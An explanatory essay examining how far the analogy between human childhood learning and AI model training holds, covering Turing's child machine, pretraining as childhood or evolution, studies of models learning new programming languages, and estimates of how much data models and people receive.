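# Human learning and AI improvement: where the comparison holds and where it fails

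## What is being compared when AI training is likened to growing up?

Much of the vocabulary of artificial intelligence comes from childhood and school. Developers "train" a model, the model "practises" and "gets feedback", and commentators rate one generation of models at the level of a school pupil and a later one at that of an expert. The comparison is about as old as the field. The British mathematician Alan Turing first stated it clearly in the paper that proposed the "imitation game" (Turing, 1950), a test of machine intelligence in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person and has to tell which is which.

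Turing's problem was the amount of programming. He doubted that the imitation game needed more than a billion binary digits of storage, but at his own pace of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would have needed fifty years to write that many. He proposed instead to program a child's mind and then educate it. He argued that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education, and other experience. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

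Turing did not expect to get the child machine right at the first attempt. An experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and build another. Turing likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. The original comparison therefore included two human processes, learning over a lifetime and the evolution that came before it. People still dispute whether the main stage of AI training corresponds to childhood, to evolution or to neither.

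Turing also described teaching by reward and punishment, in which a reward signal should make the behaviour just before it more likely to recur and a punishment signal should make it less likely. He noted that a pupil taught only this way cannot receive more information than those signals carry, so the teacher needs some other channel, such as a language for giving orders.

### Getting older and getting better at something

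In everyday use, "growing up" covers two kinds of improvement that psychologists distinguish. Development is change in the learner with age, across many tasks at once, while skill acquisition is improvement at a particular task through practice.

Working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind briefly and use it, is a standard example of the first. Song and Cheng (2026), in *The developmental trajectories of working memory updating from early childhood to adolescence*, pooled 99 studies of how well people aged 3 to 17 replace outdated items in memory with new ones. The largest gains came between the ages of 3 and 8, and performance levelled off towards adolescence, though on some tasks it barely changed with age. Cromer, Schembri and colleagues (2015), in *The nature and rate of cognitive maturation from late childhood to adulthood*, found that reaction times among 38,778 people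 aged 10 to 18 also fell with age, steeply at first and then more slowly.

Age brings both experience and bodily maturation, so it is hard to tell which one is responsible for a change in ability. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* (Kovács, Kovács and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to separate them. The researchers used wrist ultrasound to estimate the skeletal maturity of 117 girls aged 11 to 15 and gave them an intelligence test. Among girls of the same chronological age, those with more mature bones had better working memory and faster processing. Among girls with equally mature bones, older girls had better verbal scores but no better working memory. The girls came from selective schools, and chronological age is only a rough measure of experience, but these results are hard to explain if getting older is a single process.

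Skill acquisition follows a different course. *Cognitive & motor skill transfer across speeds*, a study of video-game players, describes skill as the ability to reach a goal in a specific domain, which grows with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly. On a common account, the learner moves from declarative knowledge (facts and rules they can state) to procedural knowledge (the ability to carry out the task). Anderson, Corbett and colleagues hold that continued practice after the learner knows the rule makes performance smoother, quicker and less prone to slips.

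Knowing more about a subject can even outweigh being older. Chi (1990), in *Memory development*, describes a 1978 experiment that compared ten-year-olds who had played in chess tournaments with adults who had given up chess in childhood. The children recalled 9.3 chess pieces from a position and the adults 5.9. From strings of digits, the children recalled 6.1 and the adults 7.8. Each group had only six people, according to Schneider (1993), so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the children did better only on the chess test, and their knowledge of chess is the obvious reason. Chi also suggests that the adults may have remembered more digits because they were more familiar with numbers, in which case some of what looks like development is really knowledge.

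### From random numbers to a released model

The AI systems in this comparison are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and output a probability for every possible next token. A token is a piece of text, averaging about three quarters of a word in English. The model computes these probabilities using adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters, often many billions of them. What the model has learned is stored in the values of these weights.

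Those values are random at first, and so is the output. The model contains no information about words or facts yet, but it is not quite Turing's blank notebook, because its designers have already decided how the numbers combine.

Pretraining comes next and is by far the longest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next. Its error on that token is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An algorithm calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, then moves all the weights slightly. This process repeats over a very large body of text. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that give the remaining error as a function of model size, data and computation.

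A pretrained model continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same arithmetic on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, such as requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning (RL), the trainers don't need to supply the replies. The model produces attempts, something scores them (software tests, a person or another model), and the weights shift to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A set of tasks together with its scoring method is called an RL environment. Turing's definition of reward fits RL almost unchanged, as does his worry that the pupil learns little from a bare score.

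Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all change a model's weights, which ordinarily stop changing once the model is released. A released model can still adapt to its current input. If the input includes five worked examples of an unfamiliar format, the model will often follow that format. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, and the adaptation is lost when the input is gone. Products that seem to remember their users mostly store text and add it to the model's input later. A developer can also collect new data, including users' conversations, and train on it, but this produces a new version of the model.

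Training is meant to produce generalisation, meaning good performance on cases that differ from those in training. How impressive a model's performance is depends on the training distribution, which is the range of examples and tasks in the training data and how often each occurs. For example, a correct answer to a question that appeared a thousand times in that data is weak evidence of generalisation.

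AI training looks more like skill acquisition than development. Developers normally fix the number of weights before training starts, so it is hard to find anything within a single run that grows as a child's working memory does. A larger successor model looks like a closer match to development, but it is often a separate network with its own random start, which is more like Turing's experimenter building another child than one child getting older.

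### How to test the analogy

People who liken AI training to growing up are saying that certain relations in human learning also hold in machine learning. The comparison depends mostly on five of them: what the learner starts with, how much experience it gets, how varied that experience is, what feedback it receives, and how its ability rises over time. For each, we can ask whether the outcomes match and whether they come about in the same way.

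People often find that a model's behavior matches a human's and take for granted that the same process produces both. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that this is a mistake even when the match is close, because two systems can solve the same problem with different internal steps. They apply this point to childhood. If a model sampled at intervals during training acquires abilities in the same order as children, that correlation doesn't establish that the same thing drives the change in both. Better evidence comes from changing the training data, or the order in which the model is given it, and checking whether the learning curve shifts as the theory predicts.

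The word "baseline" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. It can mean the starting point, which is what a learner has before the learning under study begins, or the human baseline, which is the measured human performance that a model's score is compared with. A model may improve enormously on its starting point and remain far below the human baseline, or it may start above the human baseline. The human baseline also depends on which people are measured. In Chi's experiment, the children would have set a higher baseline for chess memory than the adults. Shah and colleagues note that evaluators usually compare models with average human performance, and an average hides such differences.

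### A person and a model learn a programming language

When a person and a model each learn a new programming language, the comparison depends on which person is chosen. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues (2020) studied 36 adults who had never programmed. After ten 45-minute sessions of Python, the adults tried to write a rock-paper-scissors game. Their marks ranged from 1 to 92 per cent, and the fastest learner moved through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. These beginners were learning what a program is. A language model has already processed a great deal of code in pretraining, so its starting point is closer to that of a working programmer switching languages.

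Programmers who switch languages carry old habits with them. *Here We Go Again* (Shrestha, Botta and colleagues, 2020) examined 450 questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow in which someone related one language to another. In 61 per cent of them, the person had wrongly assumed that something from the language they knew also applied to the other. In the rest, the old knowledge helped. People post when they are stuck, so these figures don't show how often programmers make such mistakes in general.

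Models show a similar pattern. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, on Gleam and MoonBit, two new programming languages with very little public code. The models solved 59 to 89 per cent of hard problems in Python and Java, but at most about 1 per cent in the new languages. They did better in the new languages on trivial problems, such as computing the volume of a cube, where the same line of code works in both Java and MoonBit. Most of their failures were basic syntax errors.

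So the outcomes look alike, with old knowledge helping where the languages agree, but the mechanisms may not match. Professional programmers interviewed by Shrestha and colleagues described deliberately looking for the counterpart of a familiar feature. The model gives a high probability to whatever tended to follow similar text in training, and a count of grammar errors does not show that the wrong grammar came from Java. One could test this by pretraining a model without Java and seeing whether the errors change, the kind of intervention Shah and colleagues recommend.

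The two processes also differ in how much material they use. To teach Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models the new languages by updating their weights, Giagnorio and colleagues ran further pretraining on 28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit, five times over. Scores on the hard problems rose to roughly 15 per cent. Prat's beginners had seven and a half hours, and nobody teaches a person a programming language by showing them 28 million tokens of it. The tasks and starting points differ, however, so these figures can't be used to calculate how much faster one learns than the other.

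Further pretraining can also damage a model's ability to follow instructions. This side effect has no obvious human counterpart, since a programmer who learns Gleam can still understand requests from colleagues. The researchers therefore trained the version of the model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They then subtracted the original untuned model's weights from those of the original instruction-following version, and added the difference to the newly trained weights. With this method, which has no equivalent in teaching a pupil, scores passed 25 per cent.

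A model can also learn to use a programming language while its weights stay frozen, which is more like a person working from a manual. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Cangjie, a language that the Chinese company Huawei released in 2024. Models could search the documentation and run trial code, for up to 15 steps per problem. On 155 programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, scored 45 per cent unaided and 82 per cent with this help. Part of the 45 per cent may come from Cangjie code in the training data and part from guesses based on similar languages, but the score doesn't show how much came from each. Comparing the gain with human learning would require giving the same tasks, manual and compiler to programmers who had never seen Cangjie.

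Without tools for running and testing code, another model, Qwen3-Max, dropped from 74 to 54 per cent. A human programmer would presumably do worse without a compiler too. But a person starting the 155th task would have had some practice from the first 154, whereas the model kept nothing it had worked out about Cangjie, because each problem began with an input that held only the problem itself.

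## Is pretraining like childhood, like evolution, or like neither?

Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores in the Cangjie tests can make it look like a poor learner or a very quick one, depending on what we compare pretraining to. If pretraining was like childhood, the model started each problem as an adult programmer who could not form new memories, and it looks like a poor learner. If pretraining was like evolution, each problem was a separate lifetime, and the model looks very quick because it picked up a good part of an unfamiliar language within its first 15 steps.

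### Pretraining as childhood

The everyday comparison is between pretraining and childhood. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likened pretraining to the first 13 to 18 years of life, when people produce little of economic value while they come to understand the world. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) offers a version from neuroscience, comparing pretraining to the slow build-up of general knowledge in the connections of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Fine-tuning then corresponds to consolidation, in which the hippocampus, which holds recent memories, replays them during sleep and gradually trains the cortex.

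Comparing pretraining to childhood is appealing because of a physical similarity. Experience changes the strength of connections between nerve cells, training changes a model's weights, and those strengths and weights store what the learner knows.

Some of the evidence that pretraining resembles childhood is weak. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) finds "striking parallels" between how models and children learn, and cites studies in which researchers asked models to write as children of various ages. The models wrote longer and more complex sentences when imitating older children. But these models had already been trained, and they were imitating children as a novelist might, so the results are not evidence of the order in which the models learned things. The review also reports that a model's internal representations change during training in a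 way that resembles brain development. It suggests that the layered structure of language may push any learner along a similar path. If so, the resemblance would come from the language and would be poor evidence that pretraining is a kind of childhood.

Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder whom Patel was interviewing, thought the amounts of data were too different for the comparison to hold. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and would not make some of the mistakes models make.

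### Gradient descent as evolution

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman thinks that such differences look puzzling only because people compare the wrong things. Buckman instead compares gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training, to evolution, and in-context learning to what a person learns in a lifetime.

He starts with four contrasts between models and people. A model has separate phases for training and use, while people seem to learn all the time. Pretraining uses several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees. People can pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples, while fine-tuning needs a large dataset. Finally, training a network on one skill can ruin its performance on another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, while human skills fade slowly.

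All four contrasts shrink if we compare gradient descent to evolution. Human intelligence also develops in two phases, as the species evolves and as the individual learns. Evolution drew on an enormous amount of ancestral experience, and it can also remove old abilities, as it did when the land-dwelling descendants of fish stopped being able to breathe under water. In-context learning, which corresponds to an individual's learning in this comparison, is fast and needs only a handful of examples.

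Gradient descent and natural selection are also mathematically similar. Gradient descent changes each weight *w* by −*η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is its slope, and *η* is a small step size. Buckman notes that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in an inherited trait likewise follows the slope of fitness. Both processes favor small changes that help immediately, whatever their later effects. But a computer calculates the slope directly, whereas natural selection follows it through births and deaths.

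Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) derived a prediction from the analogy with evolution in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*. A species can adapt genetically over generations, or each animal can adjust during its own life, which biologists call plasticity. Water fleas, for example, grow a protective helmet and tail spine if they detect chemicals from predators. Evolutionary theory predicts plasticity when surroundings change often and the available cues are reliable, and fixed traits when surroundings stay the same. If weights correspond to genes, a network should store stable facts in its weights and use its current input for facts that keep changing.

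The researchers tested this on small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. In one task, each of 1,623 kinds of handwritten character had a hidden label, 0 or 1. The network was given two labelled characters and had to label a third, which was always the same kind as one of the two. It could copy the label from its input or recall it from training. The researchers varied how often the hidden labels changed and how often the labels in the input were correct. Afterwards they gave the network inputs that contradicted its training, to see which source it used. A second task, predicting a point on a sine wave from ten noisy examples, had the same design.

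In both tasks the networks relied on their weights when the facts were stable, and on the input when the facts changed and the input was reliable. The one exception was that when the labels in the input were always correct, the network kept copying them even if the hidden labels never changed. Biologists, by contrast, expect plasticity to disappear in a stable world because maintaining it uses resources. Ease of learning also affected which strategy the network used first. It began by copying when it had 1,623 kinds of character to memorise, but by recalling when it had only 100.

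Ku and colleagues claim a similarity of function but not a shared mechanism. Their result supports Buckman less than it might appear to, because any learner with a slow permanent store and a fast temporary one does best to keep lasting facts in the slow store. Someone who compares weights to the cortex and the input to short-term memory would have made much the same prediction. The experiments support the idea of learning at two speeds, but they don't show which human process the slow one resembles.

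### How much a genome can hold

The human genome is too small to record the strength of every synapse in the brain separately. It has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes 2 bits to record, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, gives 3 gigabytes because he allows a whole byte for each base pair. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Even at one bit per synapse, recording their strengths would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the capacity of the genome.

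The genome's usable capacity is even smaller. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins, which is about 7.5 to 15 megabytes, though some of the rest controls when and where genes are active. Many genes also serve basic functions that keep cells alive, in yeast as well as in humans.

Models are not limited to the genome's 750 megabytes, which would hold only 375 million parameters at two bytes each. Patel puts the largest current models at around 5 trillion parameters, or terabytes of data. Buckman concedes in a footnote that models already have more parameters than human DNA has room for, and that a model at the start of a conversation can do far more than a newborn. A reader of Buckman's essay replied that much of a network is padding for fast computation, so the essential model may be much smaller. It would have to be thousands of times smaller than the largest current models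 to fit in the genome.

Babies could still be born with some brain structure in place, because one genetic rule that connects cells of one type to nearby cells of another could set up millions of synapses at once. But the genome holds too little information for evolution to have set each of the brain's 100 trillion synaptic strengths individually, as gradient descent does with a model's weights. Nearly all the detail in those strengths has to come from experience or chance.

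Evolution can easily pass on the equipment for learning. Patel suggests that it found good hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers in a network) and good loss functions (formulas for what counts as an error). Adam Marblestone, who used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, developed the idea in an interview with Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025). The equipment he lists is an architecture, a learning rule, perhaps some starting connections, and a set of reward and loss functions that switch on at different ages. He suspects that AI researchers have neglected these functions.

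Marblestone takes much of this from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into two systems. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes them as a learning subsystem, which starts out rather like a network with random weights, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the learning subsystem's goals and rewards.

Marblestone uses spiders to illustrate how they work together. The steering subsystem has its own crude vision and makes you flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards you. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from what the cortex is representing at the time. The cortex has a concept of spiders by then, so the prediction also fires when somebody says there is a spider on your back. Evolution had to supply only the flinch and the predictor, and the rest came from learning.

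Such a scheme would fit in a small genome. The program for an eight-layer network is hardly longer than the program for a three-layer one, and a reward function, as Patel says, can be a single line of code. Marblestone also cites surveys of the mouse brain that found many more unusual cell types in the regions that would do the steering than in the cortex. Innate wiring probably needs distinct cell types, because cells have to recognise which others to connect to. This evidence is indirect, since a count of cell types does not show what the cells do, and Marblestone acknowledges that the theory is speculative.

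If that argument is even roughly right, Buckman has matched evolution with the wrong part of AI. Evolution's closest counterpart would be the engineers who choose a network's architecture and write its loss function. Turing drew the same parallel when he compared the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Pretraining would correspond to learning within a lifetime, at least in where the knowledge ends up.

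### Somewhere in between, or nowhere

Pretraining has to do more than a person's lifetime learning does, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 in *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said that a model's weights start as random numbers, whereas a brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. Training therefore has to supply some of what people inherit, which may be part of why it takes trillions of tokens.

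Amodei's solution is to place human processes on a scale from evolution to long-term learning, short-term learning and immediate reaction. He puts pretraining and reinforcement learning between evolution and on-the-spot human learning. He puts in-context learning between long-term and short-term learning, because a model can adapt to an input as long as a million tokens, but only while it has that input.

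Patel asked why companies pay for RL environments that teach a model to use one particular office program if in-context learning is going to produce models that learn efficiently on the job. Amodei replied that the purpose is to train on enough variety for the model to generalise, as broad pretraining data had done before, and that nobody is trying to cover every skill. That is a reasonable account of the strategy, but it doesn't explain why models need so much data. The view that pretraining falls between evolution and learning is safer than either extreme, but it is hard to test because it doesn't indicate how much data such a process should need. Amodei called the difference in data a genuine puzzle and guessed that it probably doesn't matter.

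Sutskever told Patel that he did not think pretraining had any human counterpart. He sees similarities to both childhood and evolution, and thinks pretraining is an attempt to do the job of both. But childhood involves far less data, and evolution may have supplied things that text can't easily replace, such as emotions that guide decisions. He also finds it very hard to tell how a model relies on its pretraining data. A model may make a mistake simply because the data happened to contain little support on the point in question.

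Amodei and Sutskever disagree less than they seem to about whether pretraining resembles childhood or evolution. Their main disagreement is about the gap in learning ability between humans and models. Amodei expects more scale and variety to make the gap unimportant, while Sutskever considers it the most fundamental problem in the field and argues that evolution cannot fully explain it.

### Skills too new to have evolved

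The argument is short, and it is easier to assess with its premises written out:

1. When people learn something quickly and reliably, either they have an evolved prior for it or they have a good general method of learning.
2. Evolution provides a strong prior only for abilities that were useful to human ancestors over a very long time, such as seeing, hearing and moving about.
3. Mathematics and coding are much too recent for that.
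4. People nevertheless learn mathematics and coding quickly and reliably, and better than models do.
5. So people probably have a better method of learning, "period", as Sutskever puts it.

Sutskever at first included language among the recent skills, but then based his argument on mathematics and coding. Those are better examples, because language is old enough for evolution to have shaped the brain for it.

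The claim is only that people learn these subjects better than models. Sutskever and Patel agree that models already do better than the average person at mathematics and coding. Neither offers a measurement of learning speed, but the modest gains from further pretraining on Gleam and MoonBit also suggest that people learn better. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this kind of case against the view that pretraining is like evolution. If pretraining only made up for the evolution that a model never had, a pretrained model should learn the next thing about as easily as an educated person does, and an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

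Someone who agrees with Buckman can answer that this counts the wrong kind of learning, and that a pretrained model looks much less slow when judged by in-context learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, nearly doubled its score on the Cangjie problems without any change to its weights.

The most questionable premise is that evolution helps only with old skills. Mathematics and coding are new, but people may learn them using much older abilities. Someone learning algebra can draw on a sense of quantity, spatial imagination and language. Someone learning to program can draw on experience of planning and giving instructions. A prior that evolved for any of these would also help people learn subjects their ancestors never encountered.

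Marblestone's account of rewards suggests another way for old brain mechanisms to serve new purposes. He imagines feeling ashamed because a famous AI researcher has heard him explain a theory badly. Shame evolved long before AI researchers or podcasts existed, but the brain can attach it to a newly learned concept. The wish to impress a mathematics teacher could work the same way, and so could curiosity.

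Sutskever could accept all this and still keep much of his conclusion. He said that whatever makes people good at learning is probably "not so much a complicated prior". An inherited advantage that helps equally with hunting and algebra is so general that whether to call it a prior or a learning method is partly a choice of words. In practice, though, a model could get the advantage from more or better data if it consists of knowledge about objects, quantities and plans, but more data of the same kind won't supply it if it lies in how the brain changes in response to experience. One way to find out how much of the advantage is knowledge is to remove a game's familiar features and then time human players.

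### Learning to drive

Driving comes up often in these arguments because the contrast is so large. Estimates of how much practice a teenager needs range from 10 to 30 hours, while Waymo and Tesla have trained their systems on far more driving than anyone could do in a lifetime.

The usual objection is that before the first lesson, the teenager had already spent about 17 years training by looking at things, moving around and guessing what other people will do. At 16 waking hours a day, that is some 99,000 hours, and 20 hours of lessons add 0.02 per cent. In machine-learning terms, the lessons are a little fine-tuning after a very long pretraining.

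Patel replies that even with those years included, the teenager has had three or four orders of magnitude less data than the self-driving systems. That estimate can only be rough, because it counts an hour in the kitchen the same as an hour on the road. The standards also differ, since twenty hours of practice produces a beginner, while the companies want a car that needs no driver.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data, so he proposes giving the machine the earlier years as well. Any general learning algorithm that exists today could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then get 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. Byrnes says that no current algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have trained a driving system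 this way, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

That last step is an inference from what companies have not done, and they could have other reasons for not doing it. A network with 18 years of general experience might be too big for the computer in a car, or too expensive to train. Byrnes considers and rejects both possibilities, but nobody has run the experiment.

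If Sutskever is right, people have something current algorithms lack, but it could be either a better way of learning or an inheritance from evolution. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, after a childhood spent mostly in his parents' house. He allows that evolution may explain this, since vision is among the oldest abilities people have. Driving therefore illustrates the gap between people and machines but does little to explain it. Mathematics and coding are better suited to explaining the gap, even though the evidence about how fast people learn them is less dramatic.

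### Models as libraries

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, doubts that pretraining involves a growing mind at all. In a passage from her essay *Stone Soup AI* quoted by Willison (2025), she rejects the idea that models are individual agents comparable to people. She calls them "cultural technologies", like writing, print, libraries and internet search engines, which let people use what others have found out. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) makes the same argument, and adds that even the phrase "an AI" encourages people to mistake models for individual agents.

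The title of the essay comes from a folk tale. Travellers promise to make soup from stones, and the villagers add carrots, onions and a chicken until the soup is excellent. In a talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik said that models work the same way. Their ingredients are text by millions of people and the work of those who label data and give feedback during training. She contrasted the tale with the legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes control. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) adds a third story, about a digital child.

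On this view, pretraining is like stocking a library. This avoids some problems with the other readings, because we expect a library to hold more than one person could read and to contain a great deal of knowledge on the day it opens. The view also leads to a useful research question. *Imitation versus Innovation* proposes using models to find out which abilities a learner can get from cultural transmission alone, and which need something else, such as contact with the world.

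Gopnik thinks that children both imitate, learning what others already know, and innovate, finding out something new. A system for transmitting culture passes on what people have written, but a child can also check whether it is true.

The library comparison is weaker as an account of how a model works. Unlike a library, a model can adapt to five worked examples or write a program that nobody has written before. The fact that a model's knowledge came from other people doesn't support the comparison much, because most of what anyone knows about history also came from other people. The comparison also fits reinforcement learning poorly, since a model scored by software tests is learning from something other than what people wrote.

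Gopnik has said she would change her mind if a system could explore the outside world by itself and revise what it thought as a result, as a two-year-old does. RL partly meets this standard, but developers choose the tasks and the scoring, and the environment is usually software. The model in the Cangjie tests also partly met it, but it did not carry what it learned from one problem to the next.

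## How much more data does a model use than a person?

Pretraining uses far more text than any person hears or reads. Patel estimates that it uses close to a million times more, which is near the top of the plausible range. The estimate depends on a few assumptions that are easy to check.

### Counting words

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has had about 105,000 waking hours by age 18, and at that rate has taken in 210 million words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 280 million tokens. Patel doesn't convert words to tokens, and rounds to 200 million.

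Measurements of young children tend to be lower. Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) used day-long recordings from children's homes and estimated a few million adult words a year. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives a range of 100,000 to a million words a month, with 30 to 40 million by the age of three as an approximate upper bound. A million words a month for 18 years comes to 216 million, so Patel's figure fits a child at the top of this range. At 100,000 a month the total is only 22 million, though that leaves out what older children read. Even a deliberate overestimate is small by the standards of AI. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay by a parent of two young children, assumes 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, a rate it calls "ludicrously high", and arrives at 105 million words by the age of four.

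The companies with the strongest closed models do not publish the size of their training data, but developers of open models often do. For models released in 2024 and 2025, Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen 3, and Meta used about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Patel guesses that the largest current models were trained on tens to hundreds of trillions.

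| Person's words by age 18 | Same in tokens | 15 trillion tokens is | 40 trillion tokens is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 million (2,000 an hour) | 280 million | 54,000 times as much | 143,000 times as much |
| 22 million (100,000 a month) | 29 million | 520,000 times as much | 1.4 million times as much |

Patel's own count of a person's words gives a ratio of a million only if a model trains on 200 trillion tokens or more, and that figure is a guess about unpublished data. The other way to reach a million is to compare the largest published corpus with a child who hears very little speech and never reads. A ratio of about 100,000 is easier to defend for a published corpus and a typical reader.

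These ratios compare total experience, which is different from sample efficiency. A model that has processed 15 trillion tokens knows more facts, in more languages, than any 18-year-old, so part of the extra text went into extra knowledge. Several research groups have run a fairer test by giving a model only as much text as a child gets. On the other hand, the totals leave out training after pretraining. Patel points out that a student may do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

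### Counting what the eyes take in

A child also sees, hears and touches things, and counting that as data can shrink or even reverse the gap. The best-known estimate comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, which gives a total of roughly 1,000 terabytes. He put a language model's training data at 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. On this count the child has had some 50 times more data than the model, and LeCun concludes that most of what people know comes from observing the world and acting in it.

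The weak point in LeCun's estimate is the figure of 20 megabytes a second. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, so his figure implies 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per fibre per second. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006) measured the rate in guinea pigs by showing films of natural scenes to their retinas and recording from ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each cell transmitted between 6 and 13 bits a second, depending on its type. The whole guinea pig retina, with about 100,000 ganglion cells, came to 875,000 bits a second. By extension, a human retina, with ten times as many cells, would send nearly 10 million.

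If each fibre carries 10 bits a second, both eyes together deliver 2.5 megabytes a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure, or about 144 terabytes by the age of four. Training corpora have also grown, to 80 terabytes for 40 trillion tokens. With both changes, the child receives less than twice as much data as the model, down from more than 50 times as much. LeCun seems to have revised his comparison in the same direction. A later version of the argument, in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, puts the child's visual data and all the text on the internet at about 100 terabytes each.

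Even the measured rate is uncertain. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, although neighbouring cells send some of the same information, so their total is too high by an unknown amount. Other experiments have given quite different rates. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites averages of 21 bits a second for one group of guinea pig cells, but only 2 to 3 for some rabbit cells responding to flashing spots.

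The estimate depends even more on where one measures. *The restless brain* gives a million bits a second for what leaves the retina, but only 10,000 for what reaches the input layer of the visual cortex. The figure for behaviour is far lower. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) reviews nearly a century of measurements and concludes that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits a second. One of its examples is the game of Twenty Questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from about a million, so if the guesser regularly wins, the other player must be choosing from about a million items in the few seconds it takes to think of one.

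| Where the count is taken | Rate | Total by age 18 | Compared with 80 terabytes of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves, LeCun's rate | 20 megabytes a second | 7,600 terabytes | 95 times more |
| Optic nerves, at 10 bits per fibre | 2.5 megabytes a second | 950 terabytes | 12 times more |
| Leaving the retina, *The restless brain* | 1 million bits a second | 47 terabytes | about half |
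| Reaching the visual cortex, *The restless brain* | 10,000 bits a second | 0.5 terabytes | 170 times less |
| Behaviour, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* | 10 bits a second | 0.5 gigabytes | 170,000 times less |

The ratio in the last row is close to the one from counting words. That is partly a coincidence, but 2,000 words an hour, at two bytes per token, also comes to about 12 bits a second.

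*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, by the essayist Gwern, dismisses raw sensory rates as meaningless because most of what the eye sends is predictable from what it sent a moment earlier. Someone watching a screen for an hour receives gigabytes of data and learns very little from most of it. Gwern estimates that an image is equivalent to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and adds that small models learn images easily. In programs that draw pictures from a description, the part that reads the description is often far larger than the part that draws. Patel makes a similar allowance for the senses and estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. A hundred billion would be about 260 tokens for every waking second. A model trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens would then have used 150 to 400 times as much data as the person.

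Sensory data could close anywhere from almost none of the gap to all of it, depending on how much of that data is useful for learning. Counting bits can't show how much is useful, but studying people who grow up without one of the senses may help.

### Growing up without sight, hearing or language

Patel and Gwern both argue that if visual data made humans intelligent, blind people would be much less intelligent, and they are not. Neither cites measurements, and group averages would be hard to interpret because some causes of blindness and deafness also affect the brain. But Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711, so a person can do advanced mathematics with almost none of the terabytes in LeCun's estimate.

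This is strong evidence that people don't need so much sensory data, but weaker evidence that they could do without the senses altogether. A blind child still hears, handles objects, moves about and finds out what happens when a cup falls off a table. Touch and movement may give the child much of the same knowledge as sight, in far fewer bits.

Deafblindness removes more sensory input than blindness or deafness alone, but there is less evidence about it. The American writer Helen Keller, the most famous case, could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and had begun to speak. She then had little language until she was six, when a teacher started spelling words into her hand, and she later graduated from Radcliffe College. Her case is therefore a poor test of what someone could learn with neither sense from birth. But her early months explain little of her later education, which she received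 almost entirely through touch.

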